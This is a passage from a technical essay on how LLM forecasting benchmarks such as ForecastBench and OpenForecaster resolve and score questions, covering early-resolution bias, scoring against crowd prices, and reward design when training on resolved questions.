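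Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one with different instructions, looked up the answer to each question. For the 131 questions on which they disagreed, the researchers added a vote from Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The system resolved 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled 5.

To check these verdicts, the researchers paid an expert forecaster to resolve a random 100 questions. The expert disagreed with the system on four. The system had marked one no as a yes and one yes as a no, and had answered two questions that it should have annulled. From this the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert annulled three questions, for an estimated annulment rate of 3.9%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. A sample of 100 can't support much more than these estimates, but checking every question would have taken about 325 hours at the expert's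 average of 13 minutes each.

If 3% of the questions had no proper answer, the system should have annulled about 45, but it annulled only 5. On its own, Gemini would have annulled none. Gemini tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed those sources.

Proving that something didn't happen was also hard. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini copies got it wrong, because finding no news about an obscure list doesn't mean that nobody changed it. Treating a lack of news as a no pushes forecasts down, whereas scoring only early resolutions pushes them up. If a resolver misses one event in ten, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 should expect the best score from reporting 0.27. The two wrong verdicts in the sample went in opposite directions, so they don't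 yet show how large this effect is.

The five models that forecast these questions gave average probabilities between 37% and 42%, although only 29% of the events happened. We can't tell from this experiment whether they overestimated because of training on news, training on resolved questions, or something else.

### What to do with questions that are still open

An evaluator who doesn't want to wait for questions to resolve could score forecasts against a substitute for the outcome. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that releases new questions every two weeks. Half come from data series, such as share prices, and have fixed due dates. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Under the paper's rule, the benchmark scores a forecast on an open market question by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast,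 then replaces that score with one based on the outcome when the question resolves.

In theory this can remove the early-yes bias. In the 100-question example, 85 are still open at the cut-off and 15 of those will resolve yes, so a well-informed crowd should put each at about 18%. The table shows the best report for a model that can't tell the 100 questions apart.

| Treatment of the 85 open questions | Best report |
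|---|---|
| Leave them out | 100% |
| Count them as no | 15% |
| Score them against a crowd forecast that has fallen to 18% | 30% |
| Score them against a crowd forecast that has stayed at 30% | 40.5% |

The third row works because the crowd has noticed that time is running out. In the last row, nobody has updated the price, so part of the bias comes back.

The disadvantage of scoring open questions against the crowd's price is that a model gets no credit for disagreeing with the crowd until the question resolves. Suppose the crowd says 50%, the model's best estimate is 30%, and the price doesn't move. While the question is open, an honest report loses 0.04 and a copy of the price loses nothing. Once it resolves, the honest report loses 0.21 on average if the model's estimate is right, and the copy loses 0.25. Anyone who picks the model with the lower loss before the question resolves will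 therefore pick the one that copies the price.

Models do copy market prices. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, and repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The scoring rule need not be the cause of the copying, since a sensible forecaster with no other information would also stay close to a good price.

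Their updated benchmark adjusts scores for difficulty. For market questions on the main leaderboard, it subtracts the market's own squared error, so a model that submits the current price scores zero. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post, applied this test to 527 entries on resolved market questions. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 did worse than the market price and none did better.

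Subtracting the market's error doesn't remove the early-yes bias, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the model's report. If the market says 30% and the event happens early, a model that said 90% beats the market by 0.48. This matters if the scores cover only resolved questions, as they now seem to. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions in July 2024, and Dominus could reproduce their published score from the 57 that had resolved by August 2026. The size of the bias depends on how many of those 57 resolved before their deadlines.

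The data questions don't have this problem, because each resolves on a fixed date whatever the answer. But early scores on them may cover only short-range forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for these questions. That leaderboard lists an entry about ten days after submission, when only its seven-day forecasts can have come due.

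### Training on resolved questions

The same choices affect what a model learns. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster, an eight-billion-parameter model, on about 52,000 questions that other language models had written from news articles. A typical question asks who will become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date, and the model gives a name and a confidence.

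The developers of the base model don't publish a cut-off, so the researchers used its release month, April 2025, as the limit for training and tested on events from May to August. The model could read only articles published at least a month before each question resolved, taken from fixed monthly archives instead of a search engine. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their text. A second model rewrote or rejected most of these, and the researchers deleted the rest. When they skipped this step, training made the model worse at forecasting.

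They also added a point to the reward for each right answer. Under the confidence reward from the previous section, an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average and "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0, so the model had little reason to guess on hard questions. It wrote "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The extra point raised the expected reward for such a guess to 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, the model still earns the most on average by stating its true confidence.

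OpenForecaster had a better Brier score on 302 test questions than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about fifteen times as many parameters. But questions made from news still depend on something having happened. If Ukraine's parliament had postponed its vote, there would have been no article naming a new prime minister, and probably no question. The training set also included 2,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Any that resolved before their deadlines would teach the model to answer yes.

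For long-range forecasts, Chandak and colleagues tested only whether answers to related questions about events up to 2028 were consistent. Training improved consistency by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. But a consistent model can still be wrong, since one that gives 90% to an event and 10% to its opposite passes such a test even if the event's true chance is 30%.

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system in which a model forecasts real events that haven't happened yet and receives the negative Brier loss as its reward when the questions resolve. The researchers saved a copy of the model after each of eight days of training and tested every copy on the same 500 questions. The results improved with training. But in an eight-day run, a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can produce a reward only if the event happens during the run, in which case the answer is yes.

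*AlphaBet* (2026) proves that when a model is trained on resolved questions with a proper score, maximising the reward is the same as minimising two gaps, one from missing information and one from misreporting. This holds only for the questions in the training set. If those questions all resolved early as yes, a model that always gives a probability of 100% has closed both gaps.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which training on outcomes improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%, but warns that too many passes through the same questions can push forecasts towards 0% and 100%. Each resolved question has only one outcome, so a model that remembers it scores best by giving that outcome a probability of 100%.

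### Fixing the set and the date

The evaluator should choose the questions and the scoring date before anyone knows the outcomes, and include only questions due by that date. Questions that resolve early because the event happened can then stay in the set, because questions whose events don't happen will count too. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) does this on a small scale, each day using 30 heavily traded Polymarket questions due to resolve the next day.

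Someone who already has a set of old questions can drop every question with a deadline after the collection date, including those that have resolved. In 2025, this removes the question about the Queen. Paleka and colleagues propose the same test, keeping a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed any of its possible answers by now. In the set where at least 3.8% of questions had resolved early, the test would remove few questions if the true share is close to 3.8%. Alternatively, the developer can change "by 2030" to "by the cut-off" and score all 100 questions. Fifteen then resolve yes and 85 resolve no, so the honest answer is 15%.

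Limiting models to a frozen copy of the internet keeps search from leaking the answers, but it doesn't fix problems with how the questions were chosen. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page describes such a test, in which models research 1,907 resolved questions using an old snapshot of the web. It still matters whether all those questions were due before the snapshot's owners collected the answers.

Evaluators should also publish the share of questions that never resolved. Suppose a model has an average Brier loss of 0.134, as Gemini 3 Pro did on the FutureSearch questions, but 3% of the questions never resolved. Each missing loss is between 0 and 1, so the average over all the questions could be anywhere from 0.130 to 0.160. GPT-5's score of 0.149 falls inside that range. The evaluator can narrow the range by checking the forecasts on the unresolved questions, since a forecast of 0.2 has a loss of either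 0.04 or 0.64.

None of this makes long-range questions resolve sooner. ForecastBench collects forecasts on its data questions at eight horizons, from a week to ten years, so the ten-year forecasts from its July 2024 round can't be scored until July 2034.
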